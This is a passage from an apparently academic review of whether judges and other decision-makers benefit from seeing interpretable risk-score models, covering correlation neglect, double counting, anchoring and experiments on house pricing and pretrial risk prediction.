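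The overlap can also make a useful fact look uninformative. If courts mainly send people with long records to treatment, those who finish may be arrested as often as everyone else, even if finishing halves the odds of arrest among people with the same record.

### Testing whether people know more than the data

The same comparison, among people whom the model treats alike, can show whether judges know anything useful that the model lacks. Amin and colleagues describe a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) that finds groups of cases that one party cannot tell apart and uses the other party's predictions to separate them. For the PSA, researchers could take released people with identical entries for all nine inputs, and therefore identical scores. If judges had given higher risk estimates to the people who were later arrested than to the rest, they must have been using something outside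 those nine entries. This test needs both the judge's risk estimate and the outcome for each person. Courts normally record the judge's decision but not the estimate, and they can't observe how detained people would have behaved if released.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, ran a test of this kind on film ratings, where such records exist. The website MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member gave the film a real rating at least a day later. Adding the member's forecast to all the information the recommendation models used reduced the mean squared error by 26%. The advantage disappeared for old films with many ratings, where the models did as well as the members or better.

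These members were predicting their own taste, whereas a judge predicts what a stranger will do. Chen and colleagues note that statistical models usually won earlier comparisons in which people made predictions about somebody else. They also found that their models did worse relative to the members when the models used data up to a month old. Similarly, a judge who knows about last week's arrest may seem to have special insight only because the database is out of date, and updating the database would remove the advantage.

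### When a score makes its user worse off

Combining a person's useful knowledge with a good model can make a prediction less accurate. Amin and colleagues show this with a mathematical framework in which the person and the model draw on a common pool of cues. Each cue is an independent, equally reliable, noisy reading of the quantity to be predicted. The person's estimate starts from the average of her cues, and the model's output is the average of its cues. The overlap is the share of the model's cues that the person already has.

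An ideal user knows how reliable the two averages are and how much they overlap. She gives the model weight only for what it adds, so seeing it can't make her predictions worse on average. Amin and colleagues compare her with a user who treats the two averages as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. This second user counts the shared cues twice, once in each average.

Suppose the average squared error is 1 for someone with no cues and 0.5 for a judge with ten, and the model has five cues. The framework's formulas then give the following errors.

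| How the judge uses the model | 2 of its 5 cues shared | 4 of its 5 cues shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Combines the two averages correctly | 0.455 | 0.493 |
| Treats the two averages as independent | 0.464 | 0.528 |
| Sees the new cues themselves | 0.435 | 0.476 |

With four shared cues, the judge who neglects the overlap would have done better to ignore the model. Her final estimate gives each shared cue a weight of 0.08, twice the 0.04 it gives every other cue. She also underestimates her error, which she believes is 0.40. The model was worth 0.007 to an ideal user, but this judge loses 0.035 by misusing it.

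The bottom row gives some support to the case for openness. If the judge sees only the model's average, which combines one new cue with four she already has, even ideal use of it recovers less than a third of the new cue's value. Showing her the cue itself recovers all of it. But a court could do that by printing the cue on the report, without publishing the model's weights. We can't estimate the benefit of publishing weights from this framework, because it treats all cues as equally informative.

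Amin and colleagues also show how these results depend on the overlap and the strength of the model. If less than half of the model's cues are shared, a user who neglects the overlap still gains from any model, however weak. If more than half are shared, she gains only from a sufficiently strong one. In the worked case, with 80% overlap, the model would need more than 12 cues to help her. But any model with more than ten cues predicts better than she does, and at this overlap it also predicts better alone than the two do together. She therefore cannot achieve complementarity, in which the pair predicts better than either the person or the model alone. With these numbers, complementarity requires an overlap below 75%.

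A better model does not solve this problem if it gets its new cues from the same pool, because the overlap then stays about the same. Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people keep neglecting the overlap, the model alone will eventually predict best. They recommend training models to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the user already has. An ideal user with at least one cue that the model lacked would always add something to the model's prediction.

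These results don't transfer directly to a court. A judge with the PSA report can see all nine inputs, so the overlap is complete. The framework implies that the score is then worthless to an ideal user, because it assumes that people already weigh their own cues perfectly. A real judge may know that a man has a pending charge without knowing how strongly pending charges predict an arrest, and the score supplies that information. The framework therefore probably understates how much a score can help a judge. Its warning about double counting doesn't depend on this assumption, but does depend on judges neglecting the overlap. Amin and colleagues take that behaviour from earlier experiments and don't test it on judges.

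### Shared errors and unknown accuracy

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) presents an earlier framework that leaves out the cues and works directly with errors. For each type of case, it treats the error of a person using the algorithm as a weighted average of the person's own error and the algorithm's, so the combination cannot beat the better of the two within a single type. Any gain must come from relying on the person for some types of case and the algorithm for others.

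Suppose half the cases are violent. A judge has an error of 0.1 on these and 0.3 on the rest, while a score has an error of 0.3 on the violent cases and 0.1 on the rest, so each has an average error of 0.2. Weighting them equally in every case also gives 0.2, giving three-quarters of the weight to whichever is better for that type of case gives 0.15, and always using the better one gives 0.1. Donahue and colleagues regard that last rule as the best possible but probably unrealistic. Their framework fits a judge who either follows a score or overrides it, but not one who adds a fact to the score, because adding evidence can produce a smaller error than either source alone in the same case, as it does with the two disease flags.

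The user may also not know how good the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who knows how accurate her own estimates are and how they compare with the model's predictions, but not how closely those predictions track the truth. If she knew that too, any new information in the prediction would help. Since she doesn't, she needs a rule that never makes her worse off on average for any level of model quality she thinks possible.

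Such a rule exists if the model's predictions track the truth at least slightly and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. Negative correlation means that the model tends to predict too low where she guesses too high. She works out what she would expect the model to predict, given her own estimate, and then moves her estimate by a small fraction of the difference between the expected and actual predictions.

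If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only when

γ < δ × n

where γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that she thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the model's predictions and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. For example, let δ be 0.4. If half the variance in her estimates is noise, the rule can tolerate a γ of anything below 0.2. If only a quarter is noise, the limit falls to 0.1. The better she is, the less shared error she can afford.

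Judges and scores could easily share errors. If police records wrongly attribute an arrest to a defendant, both will tend to overestimate his risk. Byun and Wilder found shared errors when they compared people's forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the errors was 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried to change this with a dozen combinations of task and prompting strategy. Only one, an instruction to reason against the expected view on the social science experiments, made the correlation negative, and it reduced the error of the combined forecast only slightly. Forecasting by language models is very different from scoring criminal records, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly the errors of judges and scores are correlated.

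The same mathematics applies if the person and the model swap roles. A court may know how accurate its score is, but not how much its judges' extra knowledge adds. If the judges' estimates track the truth at least slightly and their errors are not positively correlated with the score's, a small enough adjustment towards the judge's estimate is guaranteed to help on average. This gives some formal support to Rudin and colleagues' suggestion that a court could cap the size of any change to the score.

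### Showing selected facts instead of a score

A court could also give the judge a few important facts and no risk score. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that choose which facts to show for each case. The decision-maker can check these facts and combine them with private knowledge, but how much she learns depends on what she infers from which facts the algorithm chose.

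A naive reader uses the facts shown and ignores why the algorithm chose them, while a sophisticated reader knows the rule for choosing and draws conclusions from it. Suppose there are two facts about each person, a minor one worth 0 or 1 and a major one worth 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show the value of only one fact. It shows the minor fact if exactly one of the two is present (worth more than 0), and otherwise shows the major fact. A sophisticated reader who sees that the minor fact is present can infer that the major one is absent. She can also infer the missing fact in the other three cases, so her error is zero.

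A naive reader who sees the minor fact knows nothing about the major one, so he guesses 4.5, halfway between 0 and 9. His average squared error over all four combinations is 10.25. It would have been 0.25 if the report had always shown the major fact. Replacing 9 with a larger odd number can make the loss arbitrarily large.

Showing a naive reader more can also make his estimate worse in a particular case. Suppose a person is equally likely to have neither of two traits, only the first, or only the second. If the person has neither, a reader who sees nothing puts the probability of each trait at one-third, and his squared errors add up to 0.22. A reader who learns only that the first trait is absent correctly raises his probability for the second to one-half, but his squared error is then 0.25.

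Guo and Spiess found a similar effect in a simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. With the error from showing nothing set to 1, showing all 43 facts about a home gave an error of 0.236, the best fixed list of ten that they tried gave 0.385, and ten facts chosen separately for each home gave 0.160. But the algorithm used each home's value to choose those ten facts, and an algorithm preparing a court report can't use the defendant's outcome in the same way, because no one yet knows whether the defendant will be arrested.

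The PSA report lists the same nine inputs for everyone, so a judge doesn't have to interpret why those facts were chosen for a particular case. When a note gives the "main reasons" for a score, she has to wonder why it mentions some facts and omits others. Her private knowledge doesn't necessarily protect her from misreading that selection. Guo and Spiess prove that a sophisticated reader can only benefit on average from extra facts of her own, but their proof does not cover naive readers.

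### Whether a calibrated probability is enough

One objection to Rudin's argument is that a judge needs only a calibrated probability, not the formula behind it. Bayes' rule partly supports this objection, because it requires only the odds before the new fact and a likelihood ratio, and neither includes the model's weights. If a county published how often people with a score of 2 finish treatment, separately for those later arrested and those not, a parole board could calculate the 68.5% without seeing the points table.

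Courts hardly ever have that likelihood ratio, so the judge has to guess how much of the new fact is already in the score. Calibration doesn't help with that guess. Suppose 30% of all defendants are arrested again, and a calibrated score and an equally well-calibrated judge both put one man's risk at 60%. The combined estimate should be 60% if they used exactly the same evidence, but 84% if their evidence is independent in the sense that the disease flags were. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), cited by Amin and colleagues, show more generally that without data on how two sets of calibrated predictions relate to each other, no method can be sure of improving on both, except under restrictive conditions.

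A probability also doesn't show how the model reached it, which matters when the new fact casts doubt on one of the inputs. In the RiskSLIM example, a 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests has a score of 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk. So does a 35-year-old with no arrests for local ordinances but far more other arrests than the table's higher threshold. If a lawyer proves that one of each man's arrests was a case of mistaken identity, the younger man loses a point and his risk falls to 50%, while the older man's score and risk don't change. A judge would need the table to see this difference, because both men started with the same calibrated probability.

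The hospital stay in the car theft case works in a similar way. It explains away the missed hearing, which the PSA has already counted, rather than adding a new source of risk or safety. The points for the missed hearing therefore set a sensible limit on the adjustment. At most, the judge should treat the man as if he had attended, which moves him from a group with a 48% arrest rate to one with a 30% rate. A judge who had only the 48% figure could not work out this limit.

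### Whether a list of inputs is enough

Another objection is that the judge does need to know something about the model, but a list of its inputs would be enough. With the list, she can avoid the simplest double counting, such as counting a defendant's youth twice. In the framework of Amin and colleagues, she can also measure the overlap from the list alone, by counting how many of the model's cues she already has. Researchers could use the list to find people with identical inputs and estimate the likelihood ratio among them. There is some evidence that such disclosure helps. Guo and Spiess cite Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), who showed that making an algorithm's features transparent reduced a bias in how people with private information weighted its advice.

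But a list of inputs doesn't show how each one counts. The RiskSLIM table gives credit for age only from 40, so a man of 39 gets no more than a man of 25. A parole board that knew only that age was an input might assume he had already received credit for his maturity. Prior arrests stop adding points above the higher threshold, so someone just above it gets the same points for arrests as someone with three times as many. A judge who can see where an input stops counting can ask whether further differences matter in the case at hand. The judge also needs to know an input's weight to explain it away.

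A court could routinely record common facts that the model leaves out, such as finishing a treatment programme, and publish arrest rates at each score for people with and without each fact. A judge could learn more about the size of the adjustment from these rates than from the points table. A hospital stay on the day of a hearing is probably too rare for such a table, so the judge would have to estimate its effect from general knowledge, as the sociologist does with the broken leg.

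## Experiments that show or hide how the model works

We can use theory to identify what a judge needs to know about a model, but we need experiments to find out whether people use that knowledge well. The most direct experiment gives two groups the same cases and predictions, but shows only one group how the model reaches those predictions. Any difference between the groups' decisions must then come from what they saw of the model. Comparing a county that uses the PSA with one that uses COMPAS wouldn't isolate this effect, because the counties would also differ in their defendants, their judges and the accuracy of their scores.

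In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. They recruited 3,800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to estimate the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not pick whichever comparison came out well.

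### Pricing flats with and without the formula

Every participant saw eight facts about each flat: its bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distance from the subway and from a school. One model used only the bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, the two-fact model predicts a price of $1.68 million, and the flat sold for $1.7 million. The other model kept the same two weights and added weights for the remaining six facts, which hardly changed the accuracy.

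Some participants saw their model's weights, while others saw only a black box and its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two models' predictions agreed to the nearest $100,000, so with one exception everyone who had a model saw the same prediction for each flat. In the first two experiments, a fifth group priced the flats without a model.

Participants practised on ten flats and learned the real price after each one. They then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were traps: a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula prices the invented flat at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. Neither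 model includes the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both price this flat much too high.

The table gives the effect of showing the weights, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another. The effects are converted from the published test statistics. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Participants | Guessing the model's prediction | Following the model on ordinary flats | Correcting the model on the three-bathroom flat |
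|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | no clear difference | 0.2 worse |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 750 | 1.0 better | no clear difference | 0.3 worse |
| 3: own estimates first | 1,000 | not tested | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| 4: no warning | 397 | not tested | not tested | 0.4 worse |
| 4: warning about the layout | 403 | not tested | not tested | no clear difference |

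For guessing, the table compares people who saw the short formula with everyone else who had a model. For following, it compares the short-formula group with people who had the eight-fact black box. For correcting, it compares everyone who saw the weights with everyone who didn't.

Seeing the short formula made people much better at anticipating the model's predictions, but it didn't make them follow those predictions more closely. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect on ordinary flats is unlikely. People with any model priced ordinary flats more accurately than people without one, but they would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction.

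On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The results for the real two-bathroom flat are harder to interpret, because people who saw the weights made larger price errors in the first two experiments but didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. People who had no model priced that flat best.

### Why seeing the weights made people miss the mistake

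In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the short formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so the guess on their screen was close to that. Those with a black box tended to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. Seeing this low guess may have pulled their final estimate towards a more sensible price, an effect known as anchoring.

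In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard that there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its price for the three-bathroom flat about as well as people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing a flat unaided makes people look at it properly before the model's details can distract them.

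In this experiment, the researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If someone first estimates $1 million, the model predicts $1.5 million and the person's final estimate is $1.2 million, they have moved 40% of the way. This share was about the same for the short visible formula and the eight-fact black box. It didn't change significantly when the researchers told people that the black box's predictions came from a human expert.

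In a pilot for this experiment, people estimated each flat's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Unexpectedly, those who had the short formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the prediction. They had apparently picked up the price per bathroom and per square foot from earlier flats. A judge who works with the same points table every day might learn its weights in the same way. If the weights are good, this would improve her unaided estimates. But her own view would be less independent of the score, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that both are right.

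In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could not anchor them. Half of them saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, so anchoring on their guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap between the two groups on the 726-square-foot flat was almost zero.

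Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the failure to information overload: the numbers on the screen distracted users from the flat. In the first two experiments, users of the eight-fact model with visible weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and pricing ordinary flats, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and hadn't registered it as a hypothesis.

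Overload is a less convincing explanation for the short formula, which has only two weights and one fixed deduction. Perhaps people are less likely to ask whether a result makes sense when they can see that the sum adds up. The red message would fix that problem too, because it identified exactly what was odd about the flat. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The difference matters to a court because a shorter table should help with overload, but might not help if people simply find a visible sum convincing.

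The PSA is closer in length to the eight-fact model than to the short formula. Its points are much easier to read than dollar weights, but judges often have little time to read them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, and having a second model flag unusual cases. Guo and Spiess find that simple methods of choosing which facts to show work nearly as well as the best possible method, provided that people take each fact at face value without wondering why it was shown.

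### How far the flats resemble a bail hearing

People using the short formula could see six facts that it ignored, much as a judge can see facts that a risk score ignores. The fourth experiment used only this formula. One of the ignored facts, the number of bedrooms, exposed the model's mistake on the three-bathroom flat. People who could see that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and nothing for bedrooms were worse at correcting it than people who could not, although Rudin's argument would lead us to expect them to be better.

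This is evidence against the general idea that showing people a model helps them notice what it leaves out. It is weaker evidence about judges' private knowledge. On ordinary flats, a model that used all eight facts was hardly more accurate than one that ignored six of them, and the models explained 82% of the variation in prices. Someone who adjusted the prediction for the distance to the subway would therefore usually make it worse. A judge has much more room to improve on a pretrial score.

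The participants were also lay people, and they were estimating prices, whereas a judge estimates the chance that somebody will be arrested. In most of the experiments they had practised on flats and then learned the real prices, while a judge may never hear how a defendant behaved after release. Participants knew only what the table on the screen told them about each flat. A judge hears about something like a hospital stay through a lawyer's argument, and has to decide whether to believe it before deciding how much it should count. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues name judicial decisions as a setting where the results might differ.

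### When people know something the model doesn't

Other experiments give people useful facts and withhold them from the model. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong did this with sales forecasts in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026). They suspected that people take a weighted average of the algorithm's forecast and their own, using the same weights whether or not they know something about the product that the algorithm doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting.

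Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A shopkeeper knows that a school has just ordered an extra 40 of the first, so the right forecast is 140. She knows nothing extra about the second, so the right forecast is 100, but she has a hunch that it will sell 60. If she always goes halfway between her own figure and the algorithm's, she forecasts 120 and 80. She has then followed the algorithm too closely on the first product and not closely enough on the second.

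In the first experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, using constant weights, and this raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, and the error fell by 25%. This worked even when the algorithm remained a black box. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34%.

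In the car theft case, a judge with a hunch that defendants like this one have a 30% risk might average it with the 48% behind the score and settle on 39%. She would do the same for a defendant she knew only from the PSA report. Balakrishnan and colleagues would have her start at 48%, lower it for the hospital stay, and leave the other defendant's score unchanged. This approach is close to Rudin and colleagues' proposal to use the score as the baseline, and a judge could follow it with a list of the inputs.

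It also complicates the advice to make an unaided estimate first. Writing down an estimate before seeing the score may help a judge notice what is odd about the case, but it also gives her a number to average with the score. A court might do better to ask her to write down the unusual facts instead.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar kind of disclosure and found much less benefit. Its 664 participants predicted the prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, without knowing the town. They saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that used only five. The researchers had removed the three facts that best predicted price on their own, namely the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This lowered the model's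 accuracy from about 81% to about 70%. The missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the other half, so participants could not succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

One group got no information about the gap. A second group saw a single notice naming the three missing facts before the practice round. A third group saw the same notice again with every house, with the missing facts highlighted in yellow. All three groups got feedback on the first twelve houses and none on the last twelve.

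| Group | Average improvement on the model's error, last twelve houses |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice with every house | $20,226 |

Every group predicted prices better than the model did, so people were able to add missing facts to a prediction. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant overall. People who had spent little time browsing houses online did slightly worse after a single notice than with no notice. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single notice made them distrust the model without showing them how to improve on it. Repeating the notice with every house seems to have prevented this.

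The repeated notice changed how people reached their estimates. Experienced house browsers in the other two groups often disregarded the model and priced the house themselves. One of them dismissed its predictions because the model was missing information. With the notice always on the screen, more of the experienced participants started from the model's figure and adjusted it for the missing facts, which is what Rudin and colleagues want judges to do. This did not make their estimates significantly more accurate.

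This disclosure most likely helped so little because people could manage without it. They had only eight facts to look at and saw the true price after each practice house, so many in the group without notices worked out for themselves that bathrooms and quality of finish mattered. Across all groups, 62% of participants said they had taken bathrooms into account and 51% mentioned the finish. A judge has a thicker file and gets little feedback, so a list of inputs could help her more than it helped them.

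### A chance to count heating twice

The experiment by Holstein and colleagues included a small test of double counting, involving the type of heating. Heating predicted price well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the quality of finish, because the model's other inputs already contained most of the same information. Someone who adjusted the prediction heavily for heating would have counted that information twice, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

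Participants hardly used heating in the last twelve houses, but they had little reason to think about it, since ten of the twelve practice houses had the same type. The practice round is more worrying. There, less experienced people who had seen a notice that the model left out heating started to give it weight, and apparently stopped only when the true prices showed that it was redundant. A judge who learns that the PSA leaves out employment may likewise start to give it weight, but won't get feedback on whether that helps.

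A court cannot always check in advance whether a model's other inputs already reflect a fact the model leaves out. Holstein and colleagues point out that such a fact is often missing because nobody recorded it, in which case there are no data for the check.

Some researchers vary the model itself instead of what people see of it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compared recommendation algorithms in a simulated hiring task to look for designs that help a person and an algorithm do better together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people improved more with a model that contained more of the information they lacked. This supports the recommendation by Amin and colleagues to train models on what people miss.

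### Readable models against explained black boxes

Rudin's claim also implies that a person should do better with a readable model than with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) addresses part of this by reconstructing predictions from the explanations and measuring how accurate they are. The most accurate model was a black box with an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that uses a curve for each fact. Replacing the black box with predictions reconstructed from its explanations reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers say their results tend to count against Rudin's claim but do not settle the question.

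That result concerns what a computer can extract from an explanation. A judge reading the same explanation in a few minutes may extract much less, or misread it. The researchers nearly misread explanations from LIME, a common method that fits a simple model around each case. During development, they discovered that the obvious way of reading its output reversed every explanation. In court, the same mistake would present a fact that raised a defendant's risk as one that lowered it. The researchers now run an automatic check for this error. With a published points table, anyone can see whether each fact raises or lowers the score.

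Experiments with people have found little evidence that explaining a model's predictions makes their decisions more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from a language model on two tasks, one using census data and the other student data. Across 6,400 trials, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on people's accuracy, but it did affect how often they followed the AI's prediction. The most persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off. If an explanation changes how much judges rely on a model but doesn't help them tell its good predictions from its bad ones, it won't help them decide when to depart from a score.

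*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it helps people use information they haven't already used. The paper uses people's unaided decisions to estimate what they already know, then calculates how much an explanation could add. In its example, the facts about each case contained a good deal of information that people had failed to use, while the explanations alone added little.

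The wider evidence is just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most of them published since 2023, that measured whether people followed an AI system's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Interventions meant to improve this had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments studied novices, so the review provides little evidence about how people who make such decisions for a living would respond.

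### What the experiments say about omissions, errors and weights

Rudin and her colleagues claim several benefits for readable models, and the one tested most directly is that people can see what a model omits. Telling people which facts the algorithm used helped a good deal when they forecast sales, but made no significant difference overall when they made predictions about houses in Ames. In both cases, the researchers told people which inputs the model used but not how it weighted them.

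None of these experiments planted the kind of data error Rudin has in mind, a typing mistake such as entering someone else's conviction. But the fourth flat-pricing experiment accidentally tested whether people catch such errors. It included another invented flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which would probably be a typing mistake in a real database. Without the red message, people who could see the weights discounted the third bathroom less than people who couldn't. Courts that show judges a points table may therefore still need someone to check the entries.

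None of these experiments tested whether comparing weights helps people decide how much a new fact should count. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the weights, but for ordinary flats gave them almost no useful information to add. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people useful information to add, but disclosed the model's inputs rather than its weights. In a proper test, researchers would give every participant a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as a completed treatment programme, and would know that fact's true effect. Half the participants would see the score and a list of inputs, and the other half would also see the points table. If Rudin is right, the people who see the table should make adjustments closer to the true effect.

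## Experiments on how people use crime risk scores

Several research teams have run similar experiments with defendants and crime risk scores instead of house prices. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that an arrested person would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial.

Each participant assessed 25 defendants from a pool of 500 felony defendants in large US counties. Courts had released all 500, so the researchers knew what each one did afterwards. A short profile gave the defendant's age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions, earlier missed hearings, race and gender. Green and Chen built a risk score from the first five. It was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.67, about as good as the tools courts use. They randomly chose 304 participants to see the score beside each profile,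 while the other 250 saw only the profile.

Participants answered in steps of 10% and earned a reward for each answer:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again, and 0 otherwise. An answer of 30% earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. People earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate.

| Who predicted | Average reward | False alarms |
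|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false alarm is a prediction, using a 50% cut-off, that someone will cause trouble when they don't. Seeing the score closed more than half the gap between people's unaided performance and the score's. But over their 25 cases, 64% of the people who saw the score still did worse than it did, and 24% did better.

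Even with the score, participants did not predict very well. In the full dataset, 29.8% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again. If the 500 defendants were typical, a participant who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.791, slightly more than participants who had the score. Large misses count heavily when errors are squared, so participants lost more by giving high or low estimates on weak evidence than they gained by distinguishing riskier defendants from safer ones.

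Participants also judged their own performance poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they had done. Their opinion of the score's accuracy was not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their cases. That second test is hard, because a score's accuracy over 25 cases depends heavily on luck. But Green and Chen point out that many supporters of risk scores rely on judges to know when to trust the scores.

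### Anchoring on the number

People's estimates can shift towards a number they have seen, even when it is irrelevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which judges and other legal professionals showed this effect, called anchoring. In one, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled a high number gave longer sentences than those who rolled a low one.

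A risk score does contain information, so its pull on people's estimates is harder to judge. Like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in their work with flats, Green and Chen measured how far people moved toward the score as a share of the distance to it, but they started from the other group's average estimate for the same defendant. This share, which they call the score's influence, averaged 0.61, and 41% of answers matched the score exactly.

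The score predicted better than the participants did in this experiment, so moving that far was not a mistake. Of the 156 who explained how they used the score, 79 started from it and adjusted, while 58 formed their own view first and then took the score into account. Both groups earned 0.79 on average. The ten who copied the score earned 0.81 and the nine who ignored it earned 0.77, though these groups are too small to prove much. Treating the score as the baseline, as Rudin and colleagues recommend, did no better here than forming a view first. Anchoring is more dangerous when the score is wrong for the case, as when Broward County used a parole score for pretrial decisions.

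A second experiment seems to show much less influence. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, gave people algorithmic advice about defendants, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. The 7% and the 0.61 measure different things, because a person who already agrees with the advice has nothing to change. If people and the algorithm agreed in 70 of 100 cases, for example, seven changes would mean that people changed their predictions in about 23% of their disagreements. That is still much less influence than 0.61, so how strongly a score affects people probably depends on the task and on how the researchers present the advice.

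### Following a score too closely or not closely enough

Researchers say that people over-rely on a model when they follow it and it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it and it is right. These terms suit yes-or-no advice better than risk scores. Of ten people with a calibrated 30% risk, about three will be arrested again, so an arrest does not by itself show that the judge who released the person relied too much on the score. She over-relied on it only if she knew something at the time that should have changed her estimate.

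Another problem, according to Raees and Papangelis, is that the usual measure of over-reliance includes mistakes the person would have made without the model. A stricter measure counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. It requires researchers to record a first answer, which most of the experiments in their review did.

People can rely too little on a model after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their forecasting experiments, people who had watched a statistical model perform became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Green and Chen note that people forgive other people's errors more easily than a model's.

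A later experiment by Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, hints at the same problem with crime scores. They tested several ways of presenting a pretrial score to 1,156 people. In one version, participants learned after each prediction what the defendant had done. It was the only version in which people with the score did not reliably outperform people without it. Perhaps participants lost faith in the score when low-risk defendants got into trouble, or read too much into a few outcomes.

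Judges get more misleading feedback than these participants did. A judge is likely to hear about a defendant she released if police arrest him again, but much less likely to hear about one who stays out of trouble. If she detains a defendant, she can never find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Her experience will therefore make low scores seem less reliable than they are, and will rarely show her that a high score was wrong.

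### Race, class and double counting

In their first experiment, Green and Chen found that people used the same score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was lower than the estimate made without it, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

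The score had fairly small effects on the estimates. Where it was higher than the unaided estimate, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.7 percentage points for black defendants and 6.4 for white ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant when the researchers treated every prediction as a separate observation, but not when they averaged the predictions about each defendant. The score improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups.

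The likely reason for the upward departures, double counting, matters more for Rudin's argument. After Green and Chen controlled for the other facts, race had no significant association with departures from the score. People tended to estimate a higher risk than the score for defendants who were young, had missed court before, had more arrests and convictions, or faced a violent charge. The score already included all of these facts, so Green and Chen describe the adjustments as double counting. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting the record twice raised the estimates of their risk more often.

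Experiments differ on whether race affects lay predictions. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's results with those of Dressel and Farid, who found no such effect.

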